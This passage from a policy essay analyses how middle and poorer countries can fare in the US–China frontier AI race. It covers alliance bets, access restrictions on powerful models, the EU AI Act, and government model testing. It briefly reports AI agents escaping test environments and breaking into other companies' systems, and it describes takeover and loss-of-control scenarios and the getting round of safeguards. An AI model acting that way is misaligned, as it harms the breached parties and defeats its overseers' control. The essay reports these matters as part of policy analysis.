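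Verification is further off. Amodei took Cold War nuclear missile agreements as a model for a speed limit on self-improving AI, but the New Indian Express columnist objects that satellites could count missiles. From the outside, a data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions. OpenAI's proposed statistical measure of progress might help, though somebody inside the company would presumably have to do the measuring. A guardrail that only required each side to report accidents would need much less inspection, and it could be in place long before anyone knows how to enforce a speed limit.

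## What the outcomes of the race mean for countries outside it

Countries outside the race have to plan without knowing whether the United States and China will ever accept a limit on frontier development. One power could pull so far ahead that the other can no longer compete. The rivalry could also continue without a winner, or the two could agree to a limit. How an outside country would fare in each case depends a lot on whether it is rich, like the United Arab Emirates, or has little to bargain with, like Cameroon.

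### If one power wins

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) starts from two assumptions: no international agreement stops dangerous AI development, and AI systems come to do most AI research themselves. The power whose AI is best at AI research then improves fastest, so its lead keeps growing until it amounts to overwhelming military strength. A race like this has three likely outcomes:

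- One superpower achieves permanent global dominance.
- A trailing superpower realises that it is about to lose and attacks the leader's AI programme while it still can, which starts a war between major powers.
- People lose control of powerful AI systems, and humanity dies out or never regains its place.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms find it easier to hold back when they can see each other's progress. In the second outcome, however, a laggard attacks because it can see that it is losing. Inspectors who reveal the leader's progress may therefore calm a rival if the leader is holding back, but alarm it if the leader is not.

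The weakest assumption is that being ahead in AI helps a developer get further ahead. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trail the closed ones by only a few months, though the gap could widen as AI does more of the research.

If the assumptions hold, middle powers can neither compete in the race nor stop it with threats. Even those with nuclear weapons would struggle to stop it, because it is hard to specify which AI research would trigger a nuclear strike, and there is no smaller step to take first. Apart from a coalition treaty, their only remaining option is to ally with one superpower and hope that it wins, which *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls the "Vassal's Wager". For the wager to succeed, the superpower must reach overwhelming AI capability first, keep control of its AI and avoid a war with its rivals. It must then respect its ally's sovereignty,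 and the ally would have no way to make it do so.

### The wager in numbers

Suppose the patron has a 60 percent chance of winning, an 85 percent chance of keeping control, a 90 percent chance of avoiding a major war and a 70 percent chance of respecting its ally afterwards. The 85 percent matches the 15 percent risk of catastrophe that Roussel and colleagues assume for a racing winner; the other figures are invented for illustration. Multiplying the four gives the ally about a 32 percent chance that all of them happen. Even if the patron were certain to win, the chance would be about 54 percent.

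Multiplying the four figures is correct only if each one assumes that the earlier steps went well. If each is instead the chance of one step going well regardless of the others, the chance that all four go well could be anywhere from 5 percent, if no two failures coincide, to 60 percent, if the other failures happen only when the patron loses.

The chances are probably linked. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the beliefs that motivate a race also make it more dangerous. A government that expects superintelligence to give the winner a decisive advantage has more reason to neglect safety, and its rivals have more reason to attack before it succeeds. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would probably encourage governments to automate decisions about nuclear weapons and leave them unsure who is ahead. Links can also help an ally, since a patron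 that is careful with its AI may also be careful with its promises. The table compares three made-up patrons, with each chance conditional on the steps before it.

| Illustrative patron | Wins | Keeps control | Avoids major war | Respects ally | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Races harder | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Cautious and law-abiding | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.38 |

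A patron that races harder is more likely to win but leaves its ally worse off. The ally therefore has some reason to want its patron to slow down, even if that lowers the patron's chance of winning by a few percentage points.

A neutral country faces the same wars and the same uncontrolled AI as an ally does, so an ally's 32 percent chance of doing well does not in itself make siding a mistake. Siding mainly changes how the winner treats the country afterwards. If both disasters are avoided, the ally does well 42 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.7), assuming it can expect nothing from a victorious rival. Neutrality is therefore the better choice if the winner, whichever power it is, would respect a neutral country more than 42 percent of the time, but nobody knows whether it would.

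A rich country with chip factories or a large investment fund can at least bargain over the terms of an alliance. Cameroon could also publicly side with one of the rivals, but it has little to offer in exchange for a guarantee.

Tom Davidson, in an essay for the research organisation Forethought, suggests that the United States could bind itself not to crush other countries by designing superintelligence that would refuse to do so. The US could still become as rich as it liked, and in return other countries would cooperate with it and leave its data centres alone. The promise would hold only if no later American government could retrain the AI, switch it off or build a stronger one. The US would in effect hand military and political power to AI permanently, and other countries would have to verify that it had done so. Davidson admits that this might seem insane to Americans.

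If superintelligence is not near, no side wins the race permanently. Either side of a long-term alliance can then renegotiate it, and a country that picked the weaker partner can switch, though with some loss. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* makes less confident predictions about this case but still identifies dangers, including new weapons and mass manipulation. It also predicts that middle powers will lose diplomatic leverage if foreign companies automate large parts of their economies.

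### What siding bought the UAE

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) treats alignment with a superpower as one of four reasonable strategies. Alignment gives a country advanced models quickly, without the cost of developing them, and may be the most rational choice for a state with serious security threats or little technical capacity. The paper's main example is the United Arab Emirates, which Chatham House calls "a valued partner, not a vassal state".

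The UAE did win a lot. US officials at one point planned to approve about 100,000 advanced AI chips a year for the country, and later raised this to as many as 500,000. According to NDTV, some officials felt the US had got too little in return. In July 2026 the US moved the UAE into the export category it uses for close allies. It also let G42 and Core42, the country's two main AI computing companies, buy advanced American chips without a licence.

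In return, the UAE pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects, more than two and a half times its annual GDP by the figures in Fortune (2025). It also agreed to cut its AI ties with China, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. G42 is piloting a system that shows American officials in real time how the company uses its American chips. The UAE's ambassador to Washington says "We are not hedging" on the UAE Embassy's website.

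Even so, the licence-free access for G42 and Core42 ends on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies or the US government decides otherwise. The rule doesn't define what becoming an American company involves, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026). Either way, American cloud companies will own and run most of the advanced chips in the UAE. This is a good commercial deal that has given the UAE more computing power than almost any other country outside the race, but it is weaker evidence that a patron would respect its ally once it no longer needed the ally's money.

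The alliance also made the UAE a target. In March 2026 Iran retaliated for American and Israeli airstrikes by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces, and damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE. In September, Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept in only one of its zones there. Iran's armed forces had already named another possible target in April: Stargate UAE, the first part of a giant campus that G42 is building with OpenAI and other American companies. According to The Straits Times, the authorities are now likely to spread the campus across the country and may put some of it underground. These events had nothing to do with superintelligence, but such data centres would presumably be even more attractive targets in a war between the two AI powers.

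Few countries could copy the UAE's deal. A low-income country has no trillion-dollar fund and often lacks the electricity to host a large data centre. It may offer minerals, land or votes in international bodies, but all of these are easier to replace than the UAE's capital.

### What countries gain from continued rivalry

Many countries do fairly well if nobody wins the race. Chinese developers have undercut American ones and released open-weight models that governments can adapt to their own languages. Chatham House points out that such models also make it easier to avoid depending on one supplier. Japan, for example, uses American chips and cloud services while funding its own Japanese-language models.

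Rivalry also gives countries room to bargain. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes how South Korea, Singapore and India do this by delaying commitments, siding with one power on some issues but not others, and helping to write rules that competing systems can all accept. This takes skilled officials and engineers, and it can make every supplier suspicious. Chatham House recommends hedging mainly to countries like Singapore and Japan.

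A stronger argument concerns who earns the money that AI creates. Inventors of general-purpose technologies have often kept only a small part of the gains. AI needs factories, physical labour, expert knowledge, suppliers and trusted brands to produce anything of value. Forethought's essay argues that a large share of the gains would go to non-American owners of these inputs if most of the inputs are outside the United States and AI companies fail to capture most of the gains, perhaps because they undercut one another.

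Suppose, hypothetically, that AI adds $100 of value, developers keep $20, and 60 percent of the rest, or $48, goes to people and firms outside the US. If a few developers can charge enough to keep $70, the amount going to those outside the US falls to $18. Countries that only buy AI therefore benefit greatly from competition between developers, and they would lose out if one company won the race, even if it never threatened anybody.

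Davidson presents this as the hopeful case, but expects the US to become economically dominant by default. Davidson also assumes that other countries can still use frontier AI, and has rich democracies in mind. Germany and Japan have plenty of the factories and expertise that AI would make more valuable. A poor country can contribute physical labour, which is worth something until robots are cheap, but it has far fewer of the other inputs.

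### The permanent periphery

In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht doubts that the gains from AI will spread by themselves. American workers who lose out to AI can vote for a government that taxes the developers and redistributes the money, but workers in other countries have no such power over American companies. They are still exposed to AI, because foreign competitors will use it to make cheaper goods and criminals will use it against them.

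Leicht also argues that a cheap model a few months behind the frontier is not good enough for every use. It is probably good enough for translating a tax form, but in cyber defence or financial trading one side's AI competes directly with the other's, and the weaker model may lose every time. An economy in this position might become what Leicht calls a permanent periphery, which keeps growing and has better medicine and more leisure than today, but falls further behind the leaders and has less and less to offer them.

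Leicht thinks protectionism is the most likely way to get there. A government that shuts out American AI to help its own developers leaves its other industries with worse tools, and soon they need protection too. Taiwan and South Korea once sheltered young industries and then opened up successfully, but they were growing faster than the outside world, which ageing European economies are not. Leicht would rather have middle powers host data centres in return for guaranteed access to the models that run there, and invest in things AI companies can't easily replace, such as chipmaking equipment or advanced manufacturing.

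This advice resembles the UAE's strategy, so Leicht is arguing against complacency and self-sufficiency more than against taking a side. Leicht sets poorer countries aside as a different and in many ways harder problem. They usually lack the strategic assets that a middle power could waste on a bad plan, and many are already on the economic periphery.

Rivalry between governments has also begun to hinder the development of the cheap models that rivalry between companies produced. American developers have become better at stopping unauthorised distillation. The law firm Dechert explains in *New AI Export Controls* (2026) that, under the export rule of 19 November 2026, a data centre in any country may now need an American licence to supply large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Moonshot, which rents much of its computing power abroad, expects the time between its major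 releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Analysts quoted by Lin in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* expect Chinese models to fall further behind in the near term. Countries that rely on those models would fall further behind too.

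### Who lost access in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. The twelve named partners were mainly American technology companies and banks, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute could test the model, but most governments and central banks had no access to it.

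The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic told Axios, in *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), that computing power was not a constraint. On 2 June, Anthropic announced an expansion to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* repeats a Financial Times list of 14 countries. India is the only one that isn't rich, and none are in Africa or Latin America.

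The countries left out still got some benefit. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, many of them presumably in software that people use everywhere. When a company fixes its software, a hospital in Cameroon that uses it is safer too, if somebody there installs the update. But the hospital has no way to have its own systems checked.

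On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners. Three days later, the US government issued an order barring foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) shows that the order was an export control on models already in use. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes it as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

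The government was worried about a technique for getting round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including an older Chinese one, could find the same software flaws. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable was available worldwide again the next day. Mythos 5 returned first to a set of American organisations.

The interruption lasted less than three weeks, and Americans lost access as well, so it probably did little economic harm to other countries in particular. But the order should worry US allies because it made no exception for them. It covered Australia and Britain, which share intelligence with the United States, as well as China. US congresswoman Lori Trahan later said that the US should not have withheld Mythos from its intelligence partners, according to Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access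 for Australia*.

Even a race to safety could leave countries outside it without access to some models. A government seeking dominance and a cautious one would both restrict a dangerous model, and the people who lose access may not be able to tell why. Countries that ask frontier developers to be more cautious are also asking for more of these restrictions, unless they get a say in who is trusted with access.

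### What restraint could cost poorer countries

Agreed restraint would lower the risk of war and loss of control for every country, including those with no seat at the negotiations. But according to Forethought's essay, a pause sacrifices a great deal if there is little risk of AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend, because everyone then waits for benefits that were already safe. Poor countries could lose the most from the delay, since they have the most to gain from cheaper medicine, teaching and farming advice.

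Existing models would still be available, however, if frontier development slowed. Many clinics and schools in poor countries have made little use of them so far, and a year without better ones would matter less to them than a lack of reliable electricity or internet access. Rich countries would be affected sooner, because their banks and laboratories adopt each new model within weeks. The larger loss for poor countries would come later, if a treatment for malaria or tuberculosis were delayed by a year.

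As a rough calculation, lowering the chance that AI kills everyone by one percentage point saves 300,000 lives on average in a country of 30 million people. The delay caused by restraint would have to lead to more deaths than that before the country was worse off, even counting only people alive today. If the restraint only prevented a recoverable accident in an American data centre, a much shorter delay could outweigh the benefit.

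Restraint could also lock in the leaders' advantage, depending on what the agreement limits. Under a common ceiling on capability, developers behind the frontier could keep improving until they reached the ceiling. Open-weight models might reach it within months, which would help countries outside the race catch up. Limits on chips and distillation, which are part of Amodei's plan, would hold back the followers too, as would a ban on releasing the strongest open-weight models. Such a ban could improve safety, because nobody can recall weights once they are released, but it would leave most countries dependent on a few American and Chinese companies.

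Rich countries could respond by offering chips, capital or data centres in exchange for guaranteed access, or by building models jointly. Poor countries would need the agreement itself to guarantee access in a way that neither government could quickly withdraw, for example by giving them a right to use models below the ceiling at a set price.

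## Using market access and domestic law to set safety conditions

A government that hosts no frontier developer cannot license OpenAI or Anthropic, but it can decide what they may sell to its own people. Suppose it bans the sale of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can perform many different tasks and go into many products, unless the developer has tested whether the model helps people carry out cyberattacks and has fixed any serious problem. A foreign developer then has three options:

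- It can leave the market. The developer loses the profit it would have made there, people in that country lose the model, and customers elsewhere get the same model as before.
- It can split its product, selling a corrected version in that country and the original everywhere else.
- It can correct the model once and sell the same version everywhere, which makes people in other countries safer too.

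A developer will stay in a country's market if access is worth more than the cost of obeying its safety rule. The developer then compares the cost of keeping two versions of its system with the cost of making the required change for all users. If one version is cheaper, the rule spreads to other countries without their parliaments passing a law. Scholars call this the Brussels Effect, because EU rules have often spread this way. When the EU tightened its data-protection law, companies rebuilt their personal-data systems and then had little reason to run a weaker system for everyone else.

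Some writers also use the term for other countries copying EU laws, but few have copied the AI Act. A study for the think tank CEPA found two laws in Peru that follow the EU's pattern, and similar drafts only in Canada and Brazil. Such copying matters less when a developer changes its model for everyone, because the change then reaches other countries without new laws there.

### One model or several?

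In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung considered large American technology companies particularly likely to follow EU rules outside the EU. J. Christoph disputes this in *The Window Is Closing for the EU AI Act to Have a Brussels Effect* (2026), which Schwab and colleagues summarise. Christoph argues that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the paperwork, such as risk assessments and disclosures, giving European customers the full set and others the minimum. This costs little, because the expensive part is building the model.

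M. V. Iradukunda reaches the opposite conclusion in *Leveraging the EU AI Code of Practice for Global South AI Safety* (2025). The code is a detailed guide to complying with the Act. Iradukunda argues that companies that sign it will follow it worldwide, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and making a different model for each market would be expensive.

The two are closer than they sound, because Christoph makes an exception for frontier models. Reducing their risks may eventually require changes to the model, and the EU could then influence what people use elsewhere if it specifies the changes early enough. What remains in dispute is how many of the EU's requirements are of this kind. The law firm BCLP lists several safety measures from the code, and they differ a lot in how easily a developer could confine them to Europe:

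| Measure in the code | Could a developer apply it only in the EU? |
|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Only by training a second model |
| Changing how the model behaves | Yes, with a separately adjusted version, at some cost |
| Giving access in stages | Yes, customer by customer |
| Reporting on risks before release | Yes, though the findings apply to the model everywhere |

Judging by recent releases, Iradukunda is probably right about training data, and Christoph about most of what developers add afterwards. When Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, everyone who downloaded the model got the less dangerous version. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, which shows that a developer can vary its safeguards from one customer to another.

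A country like Cameroon would benefit from safer training data without having to do anything, but a risk report held in Brussels does not protect its hospitals.

A developer might also follow the code everywhere because it was already doing most of what the code requires. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compares a draft of the safety chapter with what leading companies had already promised or practised. Where the two overlap, a company's adherence to the code in Brazil is not evidence of a Brussels Effect. The law could still be useful in those areas, because a legal duty is harder to drop than a voluntary promise.

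### What the EU requires and how it enforces it

Under the AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. Releasing a model's weights does not exempt a developer from these duties.

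The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", which brings the stricter duties, if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. That is a tenth of the Californian threshold for a frontier model. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* estimates that between 5 and 15 companies worldwide have such models.

Independent experts wrote the code of practice to fill in the details, and the EU published it in July 2025. Ten of its twelve commitments concern systemic risk. Before putting a model with systemic risk on the market, a signatory must send a report on the model's risks and safeguards to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have all signed. The Act still binds companies that refuse to sign, but they can show compliance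 in other ways, as Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) explains.

Researchers disagree about the legal effect of signing the code. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that signing brings a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume a signatory obeys the Act. Schwab and colleagues reply that the Act reserves this presumption for formal technical standards, and no such standard exists yet for general-purpose models. The EU has removed the Commission's power to extend a code to everyone, so the most detailed safety rules bind only the companies that chose to accept them.

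The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to make older ones comply. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can now evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine companies. The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of 40 billion euros could be fined up to 1.2 billion.

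The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set of questions covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Chinese companies were among the recipients of the requests.

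On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, this time about agents that had escaped from test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission still had no overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. Virkkunen also said that enforcement always starts with questions and that investigations could follow.

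Some Europeans want the Commission to move faster. In an open letter, three civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urge it to use all its powers if necessary, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The signatories also point out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. So far the EU has made foreign developers answer questions, but it has not publicly made any of them change a model or postpone a release.

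### What other countries have put into law

Schwab and colleagues looked for comparable rules in the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, including France, Japan, Kenya and Peru. In June and July 2026, five researchers searched the original texts of each jurisdiction's laws, official guidance, strategies and bills. AI models helped them find and classify the relevant passages. A researcher checked each passage, and outside experts reviewed the results for every jurisdiction.

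The researchers covered four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities (and detecting breaches), and reporting serious incidents. When a completed search found nothing, they recorded an absence to distinguish countries without a rule from countries nobody had examined. They found 382 provisions in 101 documents and confirmed 205 absences.

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas according to the paper's abstract, but fifteen according to its conclusion. Germany may explain the difference, because its own rules cover only two areas but it is also subject to EU law. On either count, most of these governments have written about the same problems.

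Far fewer have created binding duties. Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22 percent, are in binding law, and ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions. The EU has 26 and Brazil has 18, but Brazil's are in rules about courts, elections and crime. The United Kingdom's twelve are in laws on online safety and crime, and none puts a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

The gap is widest in testing. Of 136 provisions on evaluation, six are in binding law, and only two of those, one in the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's AI law, apply to the model's developer. The detailed findings include Article 30, yet the abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. If Article 30 counts, two of the twenty jurisdictions have such a duty. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have drafted bills that would add more, but none has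 passed, and two Chilean experts do not expect their country's bill to advance in its present form.

The two regimes also cover different models. A Korean decree sets a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and adds conditions on how advanced the model is and how severe its risks are. A model trained with half that many operations would count as a systemic risk in the EU but fall outside the Korean category.

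Most governments regulate what people do with AI rather than what AI can do. Of the 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues found, 90 forbid a use and only 24 forbid an ability. Since 2 December 2026, for example, the EU has banned AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to 7 percent of turnover (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). A developer can obey a ban like this by withdrawing one product or blocking one kind of request in Europe, so the ban may change little elsewhere.

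Governments can also set safety conditions through a developer's customers. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates expects the banks it licenses to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. A developer that wants those banks as customers has to cooperate with the reviews. Such rules work quickly because no parliament has to act and a bank that ignores its supervisor risks its licence. But a bank supervisor has no authority over how the same model is used in a school or a laboratory.

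Counting provisions cannot show how much any of them matters. Schwab and colleagues made one record for each section of a document, so a long, vague strategy can yield more records than a short law that every frontier developer must obey. They also coded what the texts require, not what people do. Their data contain no binding provisions for Japan, but a Japanese expert told them that companies understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". The sample was not random and excludes defence. The four areas come partly from the AI Act, which helps the EU look complete. Above all, the data do not show whether any developer trained, tested or released a model differently because of a provision.

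### Leicht's case against regulating from abroad

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that countries outside the race should stop trying to influence frontier development through their own laws. Leicht considers the code's safety chapter an effective way to apply the Act but doubts that the EU could enforce it once compliance became expensive for a developer, because the company would ask the US government for help and Europe would back down.

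Leicht thinks this kind of regulation works best when it attracts little attention. Officials agree on technical rules, companies build systems to comply with them, and by the time politicians object, it is easier to leave the rules in place. Data-protection law succeeded roughly this way. But AI is now one of the most prominent issues in politics, and the US government closely watches who regulates American companies.

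There is good evidence for the American hostility. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes how the Trump administration lobbied against the AI Act and threatened countries with tariffs over digital rules. The administration also renamed the American AI safety institute and gave it the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". But Kraus also shows that some of Europe's doubts began in Europe. France turned against strict rules for general-purpose models in 2023, before Trump's re-election, when it had Mistral to protect.

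Events since August 2026 fit Leicht's argument less well. The Commission's powers took effect, American companies answered its questions, and both OpenAI and Anthropic reported incidents. Public attention may also help a regulator, because any government would find it awkward to argue that Europeans should not ask how an American company's agents broke into another company's systems. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres, and the Financial Times reports that the EU hopes the result will make a global agreement easier. Leicht, however, expects even a Democratic administration to dislike European regulation of American companies.

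None of this refutes Leicht's prediction, which is about rules that hurt developers, because answering a questionnaire is almost no burden for a frontier developer. A real test would be the Commission keeping a profitable model off the market, or fining a company a billion euros, and then holding firm against pressure from the US government.

The mapping by Schwab and colleagues partly supports Leicht, since most of the twenty jurisdictions already govern how people use AI, as Leicht recommends, rather than how companies develop it. But that also means hardly any jurisdiction except the EU has tried to regulate developers from abroad, so the general claim that such regulation doesn't work rests largely on one case, still at an early stage.

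Leicht also doubts that the EU's rules add much to California's law on frontier models, which already makes large developers publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. The EU's rules mainly add the powers to inspect a model and to take it off the market. Leicht's doubt is justified if the Commission never uses these powers and companies come to expect that it never will.

Using market access to set safety conditions can also weaken safety advocates politically. Leicht reports that advocates in the United States often have to defend themselves against accusations of importing European ideas, and thinks foreign campaigns to constrain America make this worse. In other countries, advocates who ask a government to use its limited influence on a global cause can lose their say over matters closer to home, such as defences against AI-assisted crime. This argument is strongest for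 countries with little leverage. A regulator that already has the legal powers and staff gives up less by using them.

### Selling to four markets or to one

In an October 2026 commentary for Project Syndicate, which PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises, Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and South Africa join EU members in making access to their combined markets conditional on safety. A developer would have to test each model before release and submit to independent audits.

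How a developer would respond depends on what the markets are worth to it. Suppose, using made-up figures, that a new model would earn 100 in profit worldwide, of which 20 comes from the EU, 6 from Japan, 4 from India and 2 from Brazil. Testing and an audit cost 3, and waiting for the results costs 5 percent of the profit from each market where the developer delays the release.

| Who sets the condition | Profit at stake | Left after testing and delay | Developer's best choice |
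|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil alone | 2 | −1.1 | Leave |
| India alone | 4 | 0.8 | Stay |
| Japan alone | 6 | 2.7 | Stay |
| EU alone | 20 | 16.0 | Stay |
| All four, with one shared test | 32 | 27.4 | Stay |

Brazil gains most from acting jointly. If it demands its own test, the developer leaves, but accepting a test the developer already does for Europe adds very little cost. The developer also gains, keeping 27.4 under a joint rule. With four separate tests, it would abandon Brazil, pay for the other three and keep 19.5. Companies that complain about conflicting rules therefore have some reason to prefer a common one, provided it isn't much stricter.

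A joint rule would not necessarily delay the model in the United States. Delaying release in the four markets costs the developer 1.6, and delaying it everywhere else would cost another 3.4, so the developer would release the model at home first.

The result changes if the audit finds a fault that only retraining can remove. Suppose a second model for the four markets would cost the developer 25, while correcting its only model would cost 4 in delay and lost performance. The developer would correct the model for everyone, and the EU could achieve this alone because its market is worth 16 to the developer. If the correction cost 18, the developer would leave the EU rather than pay for it, but it would still pay to keep all four markets. Partners therefore help the EU most when its demands are expensive to meet.

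These calculations leave out competition. A developer that leaves the market also loses its customers to a rival, perhaps for years, so leaving costs it more than the profit on one model. But it may expect the United States to threaten trade sanctions on its behalf, which would give it a reason to refuse the conditions and wait. Four governments acting together are harder to punish than one, though the United States could target whichever seemed most likely to give in.

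The governments' threats also have to be believable. A threat to delay a model until someone has tested it is more believable than a threat to ban it, because countries can manage without a model for a few weeks, as most found when they lost Fable 5 in June. Losing it permanently would hurt their banks and cyber defences, and the developer knows this. Open-weight models make a ban less painful by giving customers an alternative, but if nobody has tested those models properly, the country may end up less safe than before.

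Each member would also be tempted to drop out. A developer could offer India early access or a new data centre in return for waiving the test, and India would still benefit from any correction the others obtained. The coalition can reduce this temptation by keeping the test quick and sharing its cost, or by giving members something outsiders don't get, such as the full results.

Of the four, only the EU currently has the necessary law. Japan has no binding rules on general-purpose AI, India's only binding instrument covers online intermediaries, and Brazil's AI bill has been before its legislature for more than three years. LaForge and Orr also name South Africa, but it withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026, and Schwab and colleagues found nothing there in any of their four areas.

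Government purchasing would be a faster way to start because no parliament would have to pass a law. Japan's June 2026 guideline already requires companies that supply generative AI to the government to pass checks before release and again after a major update. If India and Brazil asked for the same evidence, a developer could prepare it once for all three. The requirement would apply only to products that governments buy, but the US government may find it harder to object to safety conditions set by a customer.

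Conditions on sale also leave a gap for models that are never sold, and adding members to a coalition would not close it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested, not serving a customer. The EU can ask about such incidents because OpenAI wants to sell its models in Europe, and a coalition could likewise make safe testing a condition of later sale. But a developer that sells a weaker model and keeps its most capable one for its own research could pass every audit and continue racing.

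## Testing models and sharing incident reports

A government can learn about a model before it goes on sale if the developer lets government scientists test it. The scientists give the model tasks such as breaking into a simulated computer network, tell the developer what they found, and usually publish a shorter account. The developer can then fix a fault, restrict who can use the model, delay the release, or do nothing.

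Britain has the best-funded body for this work. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in November 2023, got £240 million from the government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. The equivalent American agency gets $10 million a year. In October 2026 the British government promised AISI another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release, and that AI safety nonprofits around the world use its testing software.

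### Access by permission

AISI depends on goodwill, because it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* reports that in 2024 three of the four major developers had not given AISI the pre-release access it asked for. By April 2026 AISI had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others to test their models. It can also switch off some of a model's safety filters, so that it can test what the model could do for somebody who got round them, and not only how well the filters work.

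In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic had now declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, as Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*. Anthropic told AISI that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, Mythos 5.1. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But the announcement did not name all of them, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, so outsiders cannot tell whether AISI now has all the models it was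 missing.

Access can also be too short or too narrow. Schwab and colleagues report that independent evaluators say they get days with a model rather than weeks. Under a voluntary agreement, a developer may never submit a model it uses only internally.

*Guardrails for growth* (House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) lists the lack of a legal right to access models among ten gaps in Britain's AI safety framework. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the government had already proposed a clause that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. This power would help against a company that refuses access but has business in Britain to lose. It would help much less if the US government forbade the company to share the model with foreigners, as it did in June, because the company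 would have to break one country's law to obey the other's.

### What the Mythos tests found

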